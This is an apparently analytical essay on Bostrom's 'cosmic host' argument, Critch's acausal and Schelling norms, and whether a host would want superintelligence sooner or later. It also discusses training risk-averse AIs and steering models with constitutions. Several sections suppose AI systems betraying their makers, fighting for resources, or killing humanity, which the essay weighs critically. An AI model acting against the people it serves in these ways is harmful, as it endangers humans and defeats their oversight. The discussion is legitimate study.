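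Two years later, in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom applied the idea to AI. He argues that a civilisation that builds superintelligence has reason to make it a "good cosmic citizen" that respects the host's norms and contributes to the common good, much as parents have reason to raise their children to be good citizens.

### How there could be a host

Bostrom thinks there probably is a cosmic host, because one could exist in several separate ways. These ways differ in whether the host could do anything to us.

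| Possible host | Main reason to believe in it | Could it affect us directly? |
|---|---|---|
| Simulators running our world | The simulation argument | Yes, unless they have a reason not to interfere |
| Advanced civilisations in a very large or infinite universe | The measured shape of space | Only if they are near enough to reach us |
| Civilisations in other universes | Some theories of inflation; string theory, which seems to allow a vast number of kinds of universe | No, unless they simulate us |
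| Civilisations in other quantum branches | The many-worlds interpretation | No, unless they simulate us |
| A god or gods | Religious belief | Yes |
| Superintelligences that humans create | Progress in AI | Yes, once they exist |

Anyone who accepts the self-indication assumption has a further reason to expect a host, since that assumption favours universes with many observers.

The many-worlds interpretation is the hardest of these to assess. It implies that other branches contain a great many advanced civilisations, but perhaps branches with little weight should count for less in our decisions. Bostrom imagines a quantum coin toss that determines whether a simulator arises. Suppose there is one original history either way, and the simulator, if it arises, runs 1,000 histories like ours. In a single world, the chance that we are simulated is then about 50%, if we reject the self-indication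 assumption. If both outcomes happen, each with a weight of one half, simulated histories have a total weight of 500 and original ones a total weight of 1, so we are almost certainly simulated. But the expected number of simulated histories is 500 in both cases, so the difference may not matter to someone who judges outcomes impartially.

The existence of a cosmic host is fairly easy to accept because the definition is so broad. If there are any powerful civilisations elsewhere, somebody's preferences presumably carry the most weight at the largest scale. But the hosts with the best scientific support are mostly ones that can never reach us, and the case for those that could, such as simulators and gods, depends on much more disputed premises.

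### Influence without control

A host might still influence places it can't reach or has chosen to leave alone. Suppose people on Earth care about the welfare of conscious computer programs everywhere, and a distant host controls a region with many of them. If the host treats those programs better when it predicts that civilisations like ours will behave considerately, we have a reason to do so. This works only if the host can predict us and we know roughly what it would reward.

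Members of the host might also care about our behaviour because of how other members might respond to it. Bostrom describes a case in which one member wants us to act a certain way only because another member will predict what we do and adjust its own conduct.

A civilisation that is beyond the host's control now may not always be. It could meet a more advanced civilisation, or build a superintelligence that joins the host. The host may also be choosing not to interfere, for reasons that later cease to apply. Bostrom compares this restraint to that of parents who hope their child will take over the family farm. They could legally inject a serum that would guarantee it, but they refrain out of respect for the child, while still hoping. Simulators might refrain because interfering would ruin their experiment. The absence of any sign from a host is therefore only weak evidence that it doesn't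 care what we do.

### Could its members agree on anything?

The cosmic host could be anything from a single god, with nobody to disagree with, to many powers working against one another. Bostrom suggests several ways separate members might still come to share norms.

Civilisations might grow more alike as they develop. Some philosophers have held that sufficiently enlightened people would all want the same things, and societies with AI advisers and the technology to redesign themselves might drift towards the same values. AIs that don't do what their makers intended might also end up alike, if nearly all of them go wrong in the same direction. Bostrom doesn't count the continuing disagreement among human societies as strong evidence against convergence, because they haven't yet had this technology. That is fair, but it leaves little evidence either way. Civilisations that rely on AI advisers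 would all want advisers they could check, which might make their institutions more similar, but AIs that developed under very different conditions might still recommend different things.

Members that meet could develop norms by dealing with each other repeatedly, as human groups do, but distance would make this extremely slow. If two civilisations are a million light-years apart, a question and its answer take two million years, and neither side can check what the other is doing deep inside its territory. Such norms would probably be simple and mostly concern conduct at the borders.

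Members that never meet could predict one another's choices and act accordingly, though this raises the same doubts about similarity as evidential cooperation does. Bostrom suggests that a civilisation might also dislike the thought of others disapproving of it, and they can disapprove of a kind of act without learning who committed it. Even enemies may want the same rule. For example, two countries at war might both want an arbitrator strong enough to make them stop.

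These mechanisms matter only if powerful civilisations want to influence what happens elsewhere, and some may not. The novelist Stanisław Lem imagined civilisations that stop expanding and merge into their surroundings. Others might hide because they expect any encounter to end in war. Others might not care what happens beyond their borders, or might think that long delays make interference pointless. The futurist John Smart has proposed that advanced civilisations avoid sending messages because the recipients would then develop along the same lines, making the universe less varied. Some might be dormant, waiting billions of years for the universe to cool so that they can compute more efficiently.

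The usual reply is that quiet civilisations leave space that ambitious ones can take. A single splinter group could start settling other galaxies, so expansionists could end up with most of the space even if they were rare at first. This may well be true, but it doesn't show that the expansionists would agree with each other. And if most mature civilisations keep to themselves, the host's norms are just those of whichever minority likes to interfere. The quiet majority might have its own norm of leaving others alone.

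### Would we have reason to obey?

The simplest reason to follow the host's norms is self-interest, which Bostrom calls prudential reason. The host may be able to help or harm us, or things we care about, depending on whether we follow its norms. This reason applies whether or not the host is good, provided it can find out or predict what we do.

A divided host is a bigger problem for it. Say that following a supposed norm costs us 1. With probability *p*, one member of the host gives us 20 for following it, and with probability *q*, a rival that wants the opposite takes 20 from us. Following the norm is then worth

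20(*p* − *q*) − 1.

If *p* is 10% and there is no rival, we gain 1 on average. If *q* is also 10%, we lose 1, and we still lose 1 if both stakes rise from 20 to 20 million. Critics of Pascal's wager, which recommends believing in God because the possible reward is infinite, have long made the same objection, that a different god might punish what this one rewards. So prudence favours only norms that we think the host's members are more likely to support than oppose.

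Bostrom also gives three possible moral grounds for respecting the host's norms. The constitutive ground is that these norms, or an idealised version of them, are part of what morality is. If the host were too divided to have any norms, there would be none at that level for morality to include. This ground would also come close to the view that might makes right if the host were merely powerful.

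Bostrom had discussed that danger in 2022, mainly with human societies in mind. He argued that norms that come out of power struggles can still protect the weak, for instance when one faction of an elite makes concessions to win popular support. Powerful people who care about the weak can also use their influence to shape the norms. He added that people in a society whose norm was "might makes right" could truthfully say so, but their word for "right" might not mean what ours does. In that case, their statement would have no bearing on whether might makes right in our sense.

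This last reply seems to apply to the cosmic host as well. If our moral words keep their meaning whatever norms others have, a cruel host couldn't make cruelty right. The constitutive ground could avoid this only if our words had referred to the host's norms all along, which is hard to believe of words that people learned from their parents and neighbours. Appealing to idealised norms helps, since a suitable idealisation might remove the cruelty. But then the standard for idealising the host's norms would matter much more than the host's power or actual wishes.

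The derivative ground is that ordinary moral reasons for deferring to others or cooperating with them also apply to the host. Bostrom illustrates these reasons with examples from everyday life.

- Several people sharing a sleeping compartment on a train ask you to leave the window open. You have a reason to do so even if you are strong enough to get your way.
- A guest has a reason to follow the rules of the house, even if they seem odd or misguided.
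- A new immigrant has a reason to obey a mildly harmful law that she had no part in making, even if nobody would notice a violation.

The other passengers' wishes count because they have to sleep in the compartment, not because they are powerful. This reason therefore still applies if the host is merely powerful, but then it applies equally to powerless civilisations that our AI might affect. It also partly applies if the host's members disagree with each other. If some passengers want the window open and others want it shut, you can't satisfy them all, but you still shouldn't ignore them.

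The house guest analogy fits simulators better, since they might be said to own the house. Civilisations beyond the horizon have no such claim to Earth, and a stronger party that seized a house wouldn't gain a right to the occupants' deference. The immigrant, unlike us, chose to come and gets roads and courts in return for obedience. Her example also concerns a mildly harmful law, so it doesn't support obeying a host that demanded something terrible.

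The epistemic ground applies if moral truths don't depend on what anybody wants. The members of the host know far more than we do about nearly everything else, so Bostrom asks why a species with our troubled history should be the better judge of morality. If the host were divided, its majority view could still be informative, as it is with a panel of experts, but less so the more evenly the host split. The host's power alone would be weak evidence about what is moral. A superintelligence that wanted only paperclips might understand morality perfectly and not care about it, so we would need to know its moral beliefs, which its behaviour might not reveal.

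For now we can learn about the host's opinions only through our own thinking. Bostrom still finds it useful to imagine how a disinterested observer would see a dispute, or what a being with a different evolutionary history might conclude. He also suggests keeping our options open until we can hear from the host directly or come closer to knowing as much as it does. But he warns that the norms may already apply to how we should act, and that the host might be content to wait only if our descendants would be willing to follow its norms once they knew them. Knowing more wouldn't guarantee that they'd be willing, because some prudential reasons for behaving well depend on being uncertain about one's own position.

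### How many assumptions are there?

One commentator on Bostrom's papers has arranged the assumptions behind them as a ladder, in which every step depends on those before it.

1. Advanced civilisations are rational in some useful sense of the word.
2. At least some of them can coordinate on a vast scale, with or without contact.
3. They have stable preferences about what happens across the cosmos.
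4. Some of these preferences give us moral or prudential reasons to act.
5. A superintelligence could discover what the preferences are.

If each step had an 80% chance of being true given the earlier ones, there would be a 33% chance that all the steps are true. At 50% each, the chance would be 3%. Even the first step is open to doubt. Octopuses live successfully without technology or anything resembling moral argument, and alien minds may differ from ours much more than octopus minds do.

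Some reasons don't depend on every step of the ladder. A lone simulator could give us a reason without coordinating with anyone, and the compartment example applies to any neighbour who would mind what we do. Bostrom also thinks that cosmic cooperation deserves some investment even if it has only a small chance of working. That is reasonable while the investment is small. Being kind to weaker creatures is a good idea anyway, but a civilisation would need to know much more about what the host wanted before reorganising its plans around a 3% chance.

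Experiments with today's AIs give a little evidence about the last step. *ECL pilled models write constitutions for ASI* tested whether written principles could steer language models towards the host's supposed point of view in 30 moral scenarios, mostly with three runs each. Google's Gemini was easy to steer, even when the principles left out aliens and simulations and contained little but decision theory. Anthropic's models tended to favour human interests whatever the instructions, and OpenAI's favoured reducing suffering. The test was small, and none of these models is a superintelligence. But they were trained on similar human writing and still gave different answers, so we shouldn't assume that superintelligences from different worlds would agree.

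### Guessing at the norms

Bostrom thinks we can make some guesses about what the norms require. He guesses that we should avoid harming or disrespecting things on Earth of a kind that the host probably cares about. We should also help others cooperate, and secure resources that we can later place under the control of cosmic norms, which he tentatively suggests might mean preventing existential catastrophes and building AI. And we should be modest and not insist too much on getting our way. He suspects that the norms might have a short version that anyone can understand, such as "Loving kindness". He writes that one good reason to rescue a bumblebee that has strayed into the house is to cooperate with the great unknown.

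Bostrom also argues for modesty about how much say we should expect. He lists possible voting rules for the cosmos, including one vote per civilisation and one vote per joule of available energy, and says we shouldn't pick whichever seems fairest to us and insist on it.

The AI researcher Andrew Critch reaches similar norms by a different method. In *Acausal normalcy* (2023), he criticises the common picture in which civilisations bargain without contact by simulating each other, including each other's simulations, and so on. He thinks reasoning about each other would take less computation, and that it would be better to work out what civilisations in general would find agreeable than to look for one trading partner. He suggests that moral philosophers have long been doing roughly this.

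Payor's lemma, a result in logic, shows that reasoning about reasoners doesn't have to go on forever. Let *x* be the statement that everybody keeps a certain norm, and let ☐*x* mean that *x* is provable. Suppose we can prove that everybody will keep the norm if they have a proof that provable compliance leads to actual compliance. In symbols, this is ☐(☐*x* → *x*) → *x*. We can then prove in five lines that everybody keeps the norm.

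1. *x* → (☐*x* → *x*), which holds for any statement.
2. ☐*x* → ☐(☐*x* → *x*), since line 1 is itself provable.
3. ☐*x* → *x*, from line 2 and the supposition.
4. ☐(☐*x* → *x*), since we have just proved line 3.
5. *x*, from line 4 and the supposition.

So everybody keeps the norm without having to simulate anybody. However, the proof works for any norm that people are disposed to adopt in this way, including a norm of raiding weaker neighbours. It shows how agreement is possible, but we need another argument to work out what they would agree on.

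Critch suggests respect for boundaries, such as a cell membrane, a person's skin, a garden fence or a national border. Respecting a boundary means crossing it only with the consent of whoever is on the other side. On a cosmic scale, this would mean aliens should get our consent before visiting Earth.

A reader of *Acausal normalcy* objected that most of the participants may be AIs that other civilisations created by accident, whose preferences are even harder to guess. The reader also asked why civilisations wouldn't just merge their goals. Critch answered that question by arguing that a civilisation that agreed to merge would be vulnerable to partners who had exaggerated their preferences beforehand. It would therefore need rules about how and when to merge, which are rules about boundaries. He doesn't think AIs would automatically discover such norms and obey them, so if the norms exist,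 developers would still have to build AIs that follow them.

### What would everyone expect everyone to say?

Critch's later essay, *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* (2026), makes the method more exact. The economist Thomas Schelling studied how people coordinate without communicating. Two people who have agreed to meet in Paris but can't discuss where might both go to the Eiffel Tower, because each expects the other to think of it. If ten strangers are also trying to join them, the Eiffel Tower becomes an even safer guess.

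Critch applies this to moral questions. A population's Schelling answer to a question is the one its members would most often give if they were all trying to give the same answer. The cosmic Schelling answer is the Schelling answer for a population that includes every plausible kind of civilisation. He asks only which way a consideration counts, other things being equal, so "stealing is bad" allows that stealing is sometimes justified.

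Critch's argument about stealing starts from the fact that any complex system has parts that rely on predictable access to resources. If the parts were free to take from each other, they would spend much of their effort guarding what they had. It is much easier to explain why a norm against stealing would help a civilisation survive and grow than why a norm in favour would. Anyone can notice this difference and expect others to notice it, so "bad" becomes the obvious answer to whether stealing is good or bad. The argument also applies between groups, and between groups of groups, which he thinks makes the norm especially likely to be common among large civilisations.

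Knowing the Schelling answer doesn't commit anybody to following it. We could also get the answer wrong. In one of Critch's examples, 10% of the population would call something good for a simple reason, 20% would call it bad for a simple reason, and 70% would call it good for a reason too complicated for us to understand. We would probably guess "bad" and be wrong. If the cosmic host is as far ahead of us as Bostrom supposes, many of its reasons could be too complicated for us.

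Critch and Bostrom largely agree, since both favour cooperation and avoiding harm. Their agreement is only mild confirmation, because both are humans with similar interests. They differ over obedience. Bostrom recommends deferring to beings above us, whereas Critch expects the shared norms to tolerate local differences and thinks it would be bad for one civilisation to force another to abandon its values. By Critch's standard, a host that enforced its wishes through threats might itself be in the wrong.

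### Stealing from a coding agent

In the discussion of Critch's essay, Wei Dai questioned whether stealing would be a moral issue everywhere. When he programs with AI agents, he stops any that are going in the wrong direction and takes back their resources, and the agents do the same to their own subagents. He imagined a civilisation made up entirely of such agents, all serving one central superintelligence that had taken over its planet by conquest or by mergers under threat of war. Such a civilisation might consider stealing good, because asking permission wastes resources, or it might never think about it.

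Dai concluded that our norm depends on two facts about us, both of which AI could change. The first is that we can't make other people share our goals, so they have a motive to steal from us. The second is that a thief can gain only so much, because he can't create loyal helpers to make full use of what he takes.

Critch asked in reply how often Dai intervenes. If Dai takes over after more than half of the small pieces of text that an agent produces, Critch argued, it is odd to call it a separate agent, and we should treat Dai and the program as one system. If Dai rarely intervenes, Critch wanted to know why. Dai answered that this missed his main point, which was that Critch seemed to have picked stealing because humans care about it, and to assume that other civilisations would be trying to agree on the same questions. Critch said that he had started from a mathematical account of boundaries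 and only afterwards looked for an English word. He added that he assumed civilisations were trying to agree only within the thought experiment, not in reality.

This reply defends the claim but makes it less useful. If the shared effort to agree is hypothetical, the answer describes what civilisations would say in a game they may never play. Critics of the philosopher David Gauthier, who tried to derive morality from rational bargaining, similarly object that it isn't clear why an agreement people would have made in an imaginary situation should bind them in the real one. Dai's civilisation is also the kind that might belong to a cosmic host. Its internal "thefts" may not count as theft, for the reason Critch gave, but its conquest of the planet surely does, and the civilisation apparently benefited from it.

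Another reader pointed out that some civilisations would reject the question as badly put. They would ask separately about stealing from their own group and stealing from outsiders, and might agree that the second is good. Critch answered that stealing from outsiders is stealing within the larger group that includes both sides. His answer works best where the groups deal with each other often enough to gain from trade, which may not be true of distant civilisations.

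Oliver Habryka, who runs the organisation behind the forum LessWrong, applied the method to the question of whether we should follow our own sense of morality or the cosmic Schelling answer. He suspected that the cosmic Schelling answer would be to follow our own sense of morality. Critch replied that he wants people to include these norms among the things they consider, and that he doesn't expect the norms to override everything else.

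### What would this mean for an uncoordinated launch?

Neither Bostrom, in discussing the grounds for deference, nor Critch reaches a verdict on a launch without coordination or a good plan, so any verdict has to be inferred from their arguments. In Critch's terms, one could ask whether it is good or bad for a civilisation to release something that it can't control and that may take what others live on. A short argument for "bad" is that the release puts others at risk without their consent, and that civilisations that freely did this to each other would have trouble building anything that lasted. It is hard to think of an equally short argument for "good".

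But somebody who favours launching could ask instead whether it is good or bad to heal the sick sooner. Critch lists healing as good, and the same launch might do both. As with stealing from outsiders, the answer depends on how we describe the act, and we can't use the method to decide which description matters most, how bad an uncontrolled launch is, or how long a civilisation should wait to avoid one. Bostrom's guesses are no more decisive. Avoiding harm and being modest seem to count against a careless launch, while securing resources for the common pool seems to count in favour of launching eventually.

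A civilisation's behaviour before the launch might matter too. Critch argues that humanity's conduct during its most dangerous period is at least worth considering. He thinks that paying some attention to widely shared norms would make it less likely that we have a destructive conflict with AI or that simulators shut us down. If he is right, a race in which developers override everyone who objects could count against us even if the resulting AI turned out well.

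A norm about what the AI does when it arrives somewhere would be more workable than one requiring everyone affected to consent beforehand. Nobody can ask the inhabitants of a distant galaxy, so requiring prior consent would forbid launching for ever. A norm about arrival could instead require the AI to stop at the edge of an inhabited region and ask to come in. To follow it, a civilisation would need to know before the launch that its AI would stop.

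## Would the cosmic host want superintelligence sooner or later?

Bostrom thinks that a cosmic host, if there is one, may want us to build superintelligence and may dislike long delays, even though a norm against releasing an AI that its makers can't control would seem to favour waiting. His argument is about what the host would prefer, which could differ from what is best for people on Earth.

He starts from the premise that the host has little influence here at present, unless it is running our world on a computer. Most people have no idea what its norms require and little motivation to follow them. Even if everyone wanted to obey, they could do almost nothing beyond the Earth's surface. A superintelligence would be better at working out the norms and understanding any reasons for following them, and it could act on them across a vast region. So a host that cares what happens in our part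 of the universe might welcome one.

In the best case, the AI would want whatever the host wanted. If it concluded that the host would rather it didn't exist, it would shut itself down. It would also be a better judge of that than we are, so the host would risk little by letting us build it. Bostrom grants that an AI that shuts itself down may not be quite as good as one that never existed. For instance, it might leave behind a civilisation that depends on it, or engineers who know how to build another AI that wouldn't shut itself down.

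An AI whose aims differ from the host's could still be useful to the host if it cooperated well, because it could trade with the host's members and help uphold their norms. But an AI prone to conflict might be worse for the host than no AI. The host would therefore want us to build a superintelligence only if it expected our region to be better with one.

The shutdown argument assumes that the AI can find out what the host wants. Intelligence may not be enough for that, since no amount of thinking lets anybody observe what lies beyond the cosmic horizon. An AI that was confident but wrong about the host's norms would act on its mistake with far more power than we have. The host is safe from that only if the AI knows how unsure it should be.

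### The passage of time

Bostrom considers three ways a delay could matter to the host, and the passage of time itself is the least important. A century is negligible on an astronomical scale, and by waiting that long we would lose only a minute share of the galaxies within reach.

A host that cares about individuals on Earth might still mind a delay. Bostrom estimates that about 5% of all the people who have ever lived are alive today, and that around 60 million die each year. At that rate, about 600 million people would die during a ten-year delay, or roughly 0.4% of everyone who has ever lived. The share of animals would be much smaller, because nearly all the animals that ever lived died long before there were people, and even today's enormous livestock population is small by comparison.

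Digital minds could be the exception. Bostrom suggests that if AIs have minds at all, their number, adjusted for sophistication, may be doubling about once a year. At that rate, each year contains as much digital life as all earlier years combined, so one extra year would double the amount lived before superintelligence. Whether the host would welcome that presumably depends on how well those lives go. It is also unclear what counts as death for a program that can be restarted from a saved copy.

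The calculation changes if we live in a simulation. It may have started recently, in which case the people now alive could be a large fraction of all the people in it, and the simulators might be able to continue the lives of those who have died. The simulators might also care about the cost of computing. If they plan to end the simulation in a particular year, a late superintelligence could save them money, presumably because a world that contains one takes more computation to run. If they plan to end it when superintelligence arrives, a delay would cost them more because the simulation would run for longer, but the inhabitants would have an excellent reason to delay because their world would last longer.

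### Pauses that might never end

A delay matters more to the host if it raises the risk that nobody ever builds superintelligence. Not every delay does, since a reckless race could lead to a war that destroys civilisation first. But Bostrom finds it plausible that most delays do.

Natural disasters are very unlikely to end human civilisation within a few centuries, so the danger comes mainly from people. Bostrom thinks the current yearly risk of extinction is quite low, but he expects it to rise as biotechnology, drones and other weapons improve. He is less confident that the yearly risk of permanent stagnation is low. AI weaker than superintelligence could make stagnation easier to enforce, for example by automatically censoring dissent or by detecting lies, which could keep one point of view dominant forever.

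People might also not notice the decisive moment when it happened. Bostrom compares civilisation to a supertanker that has come to a halt. The decisive moment may have been earlier, when somebody destroyed the engine, or earlier still, when pirates boarded unseen.

To show that the kind of delay matters as well as its length, he describes two pauses of six months.

- **One developer pauses.** Many developers are racing, and one of them is about a year ahead. It works out how to build superintelligence, then voluntarily waits six months to check that its safety measures work.
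- **The whole world pauses.** Shortly before superintelligence becomes possible, opponents of AI persuade world leaders to forbid anyone to run advanced AI models for six months.

The lead developer's pause will probably end by itself, because its competitors will catch up. The worldwide pause might not, because public opinion could harden while it lasts, and the agencies that enforce it would gain staff, powers and perhaps an interest in extending their mandate. Bostrom therefore thinks the worldwide pause adds more to the risk that nobody ever builds superintelligence. He has a similar worry about delays that depend on stigmatising AI or on building institutions able to police it everywhere, and about delays that result from a general collapse.

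This comparison seems right but incomplete, because competition also limits how much good the lead developer's pause can do. Six months may not be enough to find and repair a fault, and the developer can't extend the pause without losing its lead. In late 2026, no developer is a year ahead of its nearest rival. A worldwide pause could last as long as it takes to find and repair the fault.

The host might prefer a worldwide pause to a private one, even if only the worldwide pause could become permanent. Suppose the host values a friendly AI at 1 and everything else at 0, and an immediate launch has a 50% chance of producing a friendly AI. If a private pause always ends and raises that chance to 52%, it is worth 0.52. If a worldwide pause has a 10% risk of becoming permanent but otherwise raises the chance to 60%, it is worth 0.9 × 0.6, or 0.54.

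The terms of a worldwide pause could also reduce the risk. The pause in Bostrom's example bans running advanced models, which would prevent researchers from studying the systems that worry them. A treaty could instead ban only the training of more powerful models. It could also lapse unless the signatories voted to renew it, and set in advance which test results would allow a launch. People who feared the pause would be permanent might then have less reason to oppose it.

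### Would a later AI be a better one?

The host would presumably also care about what kind of AI arrives. Bostrom thinks this could be important but can't tell whether a delay would help.

A later AI is more likely to have the values its makers intended, because researchers would have had longer to work out how to give it those values. But computer chips would keep accumulating during the delay, so whoever built a superintelligence could run it on far more hardware at once. It might then improve very suddenly, leaving its makers little time to correct their mistakes.

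We also don't know whether the host would prefer an AI that shared its makers' values. Suppose that a delay raises the chance of getting such an AI from 40% to 60%. If 70% of AIs that share human values are friendly to the host, but only 30% of those that don't, the overall chance of a friendly AI rises from 46% to 54%. The host gains only eight percentage points, compared with humanity's 20. If the two kinds of AI were equally likely to be friendly, the host would gain nothing from humanity's better odds, and if the 70% and 30% were reversed, it would lose eight points.

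A delay might also give people time to recognise the reasons for respecting cosmic norms. A superintelligence would presumably recognise these reasons on its own, but it would act on the purely moral ones only if it cared about morality.

Bostrom is very doubtful of one argument that the AI's character hardly matters to the host. The argument assumes that the host consists of a great many superintelligences built by civilisations like ours, and that among them they already have every goal we might give our AI. Ours would then be one more random draw from the same pool, which seems fair to everybody. He objects that the host may include gods or other beings that nobody like us created, and that its norms may reflect power or resources rather than numbers. Some goals also refer to whoever has them. If every member of the host wants high reward for itself, another AI that wants high reward for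 itself does them no good. They would prefer an AI that wanted the host's members to get high reward.

### How bad is an unfriendly AI?

Since the passage of time matters little and the effect on character is unclear, Bostrom concludes that the host would mainly object to delays that make it significantly more likely that we never create superintelligence. If a delay didn't do that, the host might prefer us to take the time to solve alignment, provided the resulting AI was friendly enough to the host.

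An example with invented numbers shows how much the answer depends on the host's view of a failed launch. The host values a friendly AI at 1, no AI at 0 and an unfriendly AI at *u*. A launch now has a 50% chance of producing a friendly AI. A delay raises that chance to 60% but has a risk *q* of becoming permanent.

- Launching now is worth 0.5 + 0.5*u*.
- Delaying is worth (1 − *q*)(0.6 + 0.4*u*).

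If an unfriendly AI is worth 0, launching now is worth 0.5 on average and delaying is worth 0.6(1 − *q*), so delaying is better only if *q* is below one sixth. If an unfriendly AI is worth −1, launching now is worth 0 on average and delaying is worth 0.2(1 − *q*), so delaying is better unless the delay is certain to be permanent.

| Value of an unfriendly AI (*u*) | Launch now | Delay that is sure to end | Delay is better if the risk of permanence is |
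|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.80 | below 6% |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.60 | below 17% |
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 0.40 | below 38% |
| −1 | 0 | 0.20 | anything short of certainty |
| −2 | −0.50 | −0.20 | anything at all |

In the last row, even a delayed launch is worse than no AI, so the host would hope that the delay never ended. At the other extreme, if an unfriendly AI is half as good as a friendly one, the host would accept very little risk of the delay becoming permanent in exchange for better odds of a friendly AI.

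The limit also depends on how much the delay improves the chance of a friendly AI. With *u* at zero, the limit rises from 17% to 44% if the delay raises that chance to 90%, and falls to about 4% if the delay adds only two percentage points to it. If each year of waiting carried a 1% risk of permanent stagnation, a host with a limit of one sixth would want the delay to end after about 18 years, or sooner if the improvement was smaller.

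Different hosts would probably assign different values to *u*. An AI on Earth cannot reach civilisations beyond the horizon, so if they care only about themselves, *u* is close to zero. If they also care about suffering wherever it occurs, an AI that created a great deal of it could be far worse for them than an empty galaxy. Neighbours the AI could reach would have the most to lose, since it might take their space or attack them. They would also lose less if we never launched, because they could settle our region themselves. If our never launching is worth 0.25 to them, the limit in the second row rises from 17% to 29%.

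Bostrom's dislike of long delays therefore makes most sense for a distant host that regards a failed launch as a missed opportunity, since a host that regards it as a disaster would be much more patient. Nobody knows which kind we have, if we have one, but in this example uncertainty favours patience. If *u* is equally likely to be 0 or −1, its average is −0.5, so we should accept a risk of up to 38%, more than twice the limit when *u* is 0.

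### Which AIs would the host accept?

Bostrom suggests that the host would care less about what an AI wants than about how well it cooperates. An AI's cooperativeness depends partly on its decision theory and partly on whether its values are resource-satiable, meaning that a modest share of available resources can largely satisfy them. He thinks human values are quite satiable. We would much rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1% chance of a hundred galaxies, whereas an AI that wanted as many paperclips as possible would be indifferent between the two.

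Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) describes an exact version of such a preference, although it is about relations between AIs and people rather than aliens. An AI with wealth *w* gets a utility of

*u*(*w*) = 1 − *e*<sup>−α*w*</sup>,

where α determines how quickly the AI has enough. This is called constant absolute risk aversion (CARA). Utility rises steeply at first and then flattens out just below 1, so an enormous fortune is hardly better than a moderate one. With α at 0.01 per dollar, the AI would take $40 for sure over an even chance of $100 or nothing. It would even prefer a 51% chance of $394 to a 50% chance of owning the universe.

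The same curve shows why the host might like such an AI. Suppose the unit is a galaxy, α is 1, and the AI has nothing yet but has a 50% chance of winning a war for everything within reach. An offer of 0.71 of a galaxy would be enough to keep the peace, if the AI believed the offer was 99% reliable. An AI that valued every galaxy equally would demand just over half the galaxies within reach.

Once the AI has something to lose, it becomes more cautious still. If it owned ten galaxies and would lose them all in a failed attack, it would attack only with a chance of success above 99.995%. But this caution doesn't protect a neighbour so weak that the AI could be certain of winning, because taking the neighbour's planet would still bring the AI a tiny gain. The AI might also want extra resources for defence if it feared a hostile power. So the weakest neighbours of a satiable AI, which may include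 civilisations like ours, are safe only if the AI also respects others.

Forethought also warns that an AI that cared only about human welfare, and was risk-averse about it, might drive humanity extinct to rule out a hellish future. Forethought therefore advises against combining CARA with the unconstrained pursuit of welfare.

An AI can be friendly to the host without being good for people, and the other way round.

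| What the AI does | For people on Earth | For the host |
|---|---|---|
| Serves people who are content with a modest share | Good | Probably acceptable |
| Serves people who want every galaxy | Good, if they win | A rival |
| Kills everyone to make a planet's worth of paperclips, then stops | A catastrophe | Harmless, unless the host cares about us |
| Turns every galaxy it can reach into paperclips | A catastrophe | A rival, unless the host wants paperclips too |

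The exception in the last row could apply if nearly all AIs that go wrong end up with the same goal, as Bostrom thinks possible. The host might then consist mostly of such AIs, and it might well prefer ours to go wrong too, however many resources the common goal required. If failures instead produced several competing goals that all needed a lot of resources, the host would have reason to hope that we solved alignment.

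If the cosmic host hoped our AI would betray us, we might have prudential reasons to fear it, but its preferences would hardly give us a moral reason to launch superintelligence early.

### Can an AI be both satiable and cooperative?

The two features that Bostrom associates with cooperativeness may conflict. Evidential decision theory would give an AI a reason to help distant agents. But Wilkinson (2022), in *Can an evidentialist be risk-averse?*, argues that the same theory makes an agent risk-neutral in moral decisions.

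Suppose you can either save one drowning person for certain or spin a roulette wheel with a 1 in 37 chance of saving 38 people. The wheel saves slightly more people on average, but a risk-averse person would save the one. If the utility of saving people is the square root of their number, the sure rescue is worth 1 and the wheel only about 0.17. Someone who follows evidential decision theory must also consider everyone elsewhere who faces the same choice and decides as she does. If a thousand of them choose the sure rescue, they save 1,000 people. If they all spin, they save about 1,027 on average, and the total is unlikely to be very far from that. Spinning is then better on the same square-root scale, because the risk shrinks relative to the total as the number of such agents grows.

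An AI deciding whether to fight for a galaxy could reason the same way. It might lose, but about half of the similar AIs elsewhere would win, and together they might gain more than if they had all settled for a small share. This applies only if the AI cares about what happens in places it will never see. Unfortunately, the concern that would make it willing to cooperate with distant agents could therefore also give it a reason to fight.

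CARA is an exception. Under CARA, the sure amount that an agent would accept in place of a thousand independent copies of a gamble is a thousand times the amount it would accept in place of one. So if it prefers a given sure amount to one gamble, it also prefers a thousand times that amount to a thousand gambles. Forethought gives this as one reason to expect that an AI wouldn't reason its way out of CARA, but accepts that real AIs could only approximate it. Human values may be satiable without fitting CARA, so an AI that shared them and reasoned evidentially might become less modest than Bostrom hopes.

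Some experiments have now tested whether developers can train such preferences. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) wrote first-person descriptions of a risk-averse character and trained four language models to behave as if they were always given the description. They then tested the models on gambles in a format not used in training.

It worked well for two Gemma models, which nearly matched versions that had the description in their instructions. The two Qwen models improved much less on the main test, but they did very well when the gambles took a different form, such as a free choice of how much to invest. The larger Gemma model became too cautious and turned down risks it should have accepted.

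As a side effect, the training made all four models more inclined to prefer immediate rewards and somewhat less likely to agree with evidential decision theory. Dhoot and colleagues think a small shift away from evidential decision theory suits a risk-averse AI, for the reason Wilkinson gives. A host that hoped for cooperation without contact might be less pleased. The shift was small and the models had at most 31 billion parameters, so this is only weak evidence that the conflict arises in practice.

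### An experiment with constitutions

A more direct way to make an AI friendly to the host would be to tell it about the host. *Cosmic Host Moral Parliament*, the 2026 project that produced the 30-scenario test described earlier, tried this with constitutions, which are written principles for an AI to follow. Language models played six delegates, five representing human traditions, such as Kant's ethics and the Kyoto School of Japanese philosophy, and one representing the cosmic host. The delegates proposed changes to each of 37 clauses in a draft modelled on an early Anthropic constitution, and the proposals were then combined. One of the resulting constitutions assumed a 10% chance that the host exists, and another assumed a 90% chance.

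The experimenter then gave models either such a constitution or none, and tested them on the 30 scenarios, which are dilemmas drawn from science fiction, fantasy and indigenous myth. In each, a model could put human welfare first, reduce suffering, or do what the host would supposedly want. Most models answered each dilemma three times, giving 90 answers, so a change of one percentage point is about one answer.

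Without a constitution, Google's Gemini 3 Pro chose the host's side in 18% of cases. The constitution written with 90% confidence in the host raised this to 35%, and the one written with 10% confidence lowered it by 15 points. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved ten points towards the host, but Opus 4.5 moved only four. With the constitution, Opus 4.5 gave less weight to human welfare but mostly switched to reducing suffering. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 hardly moved, and GPT-5.1 sided with the host less often than before.

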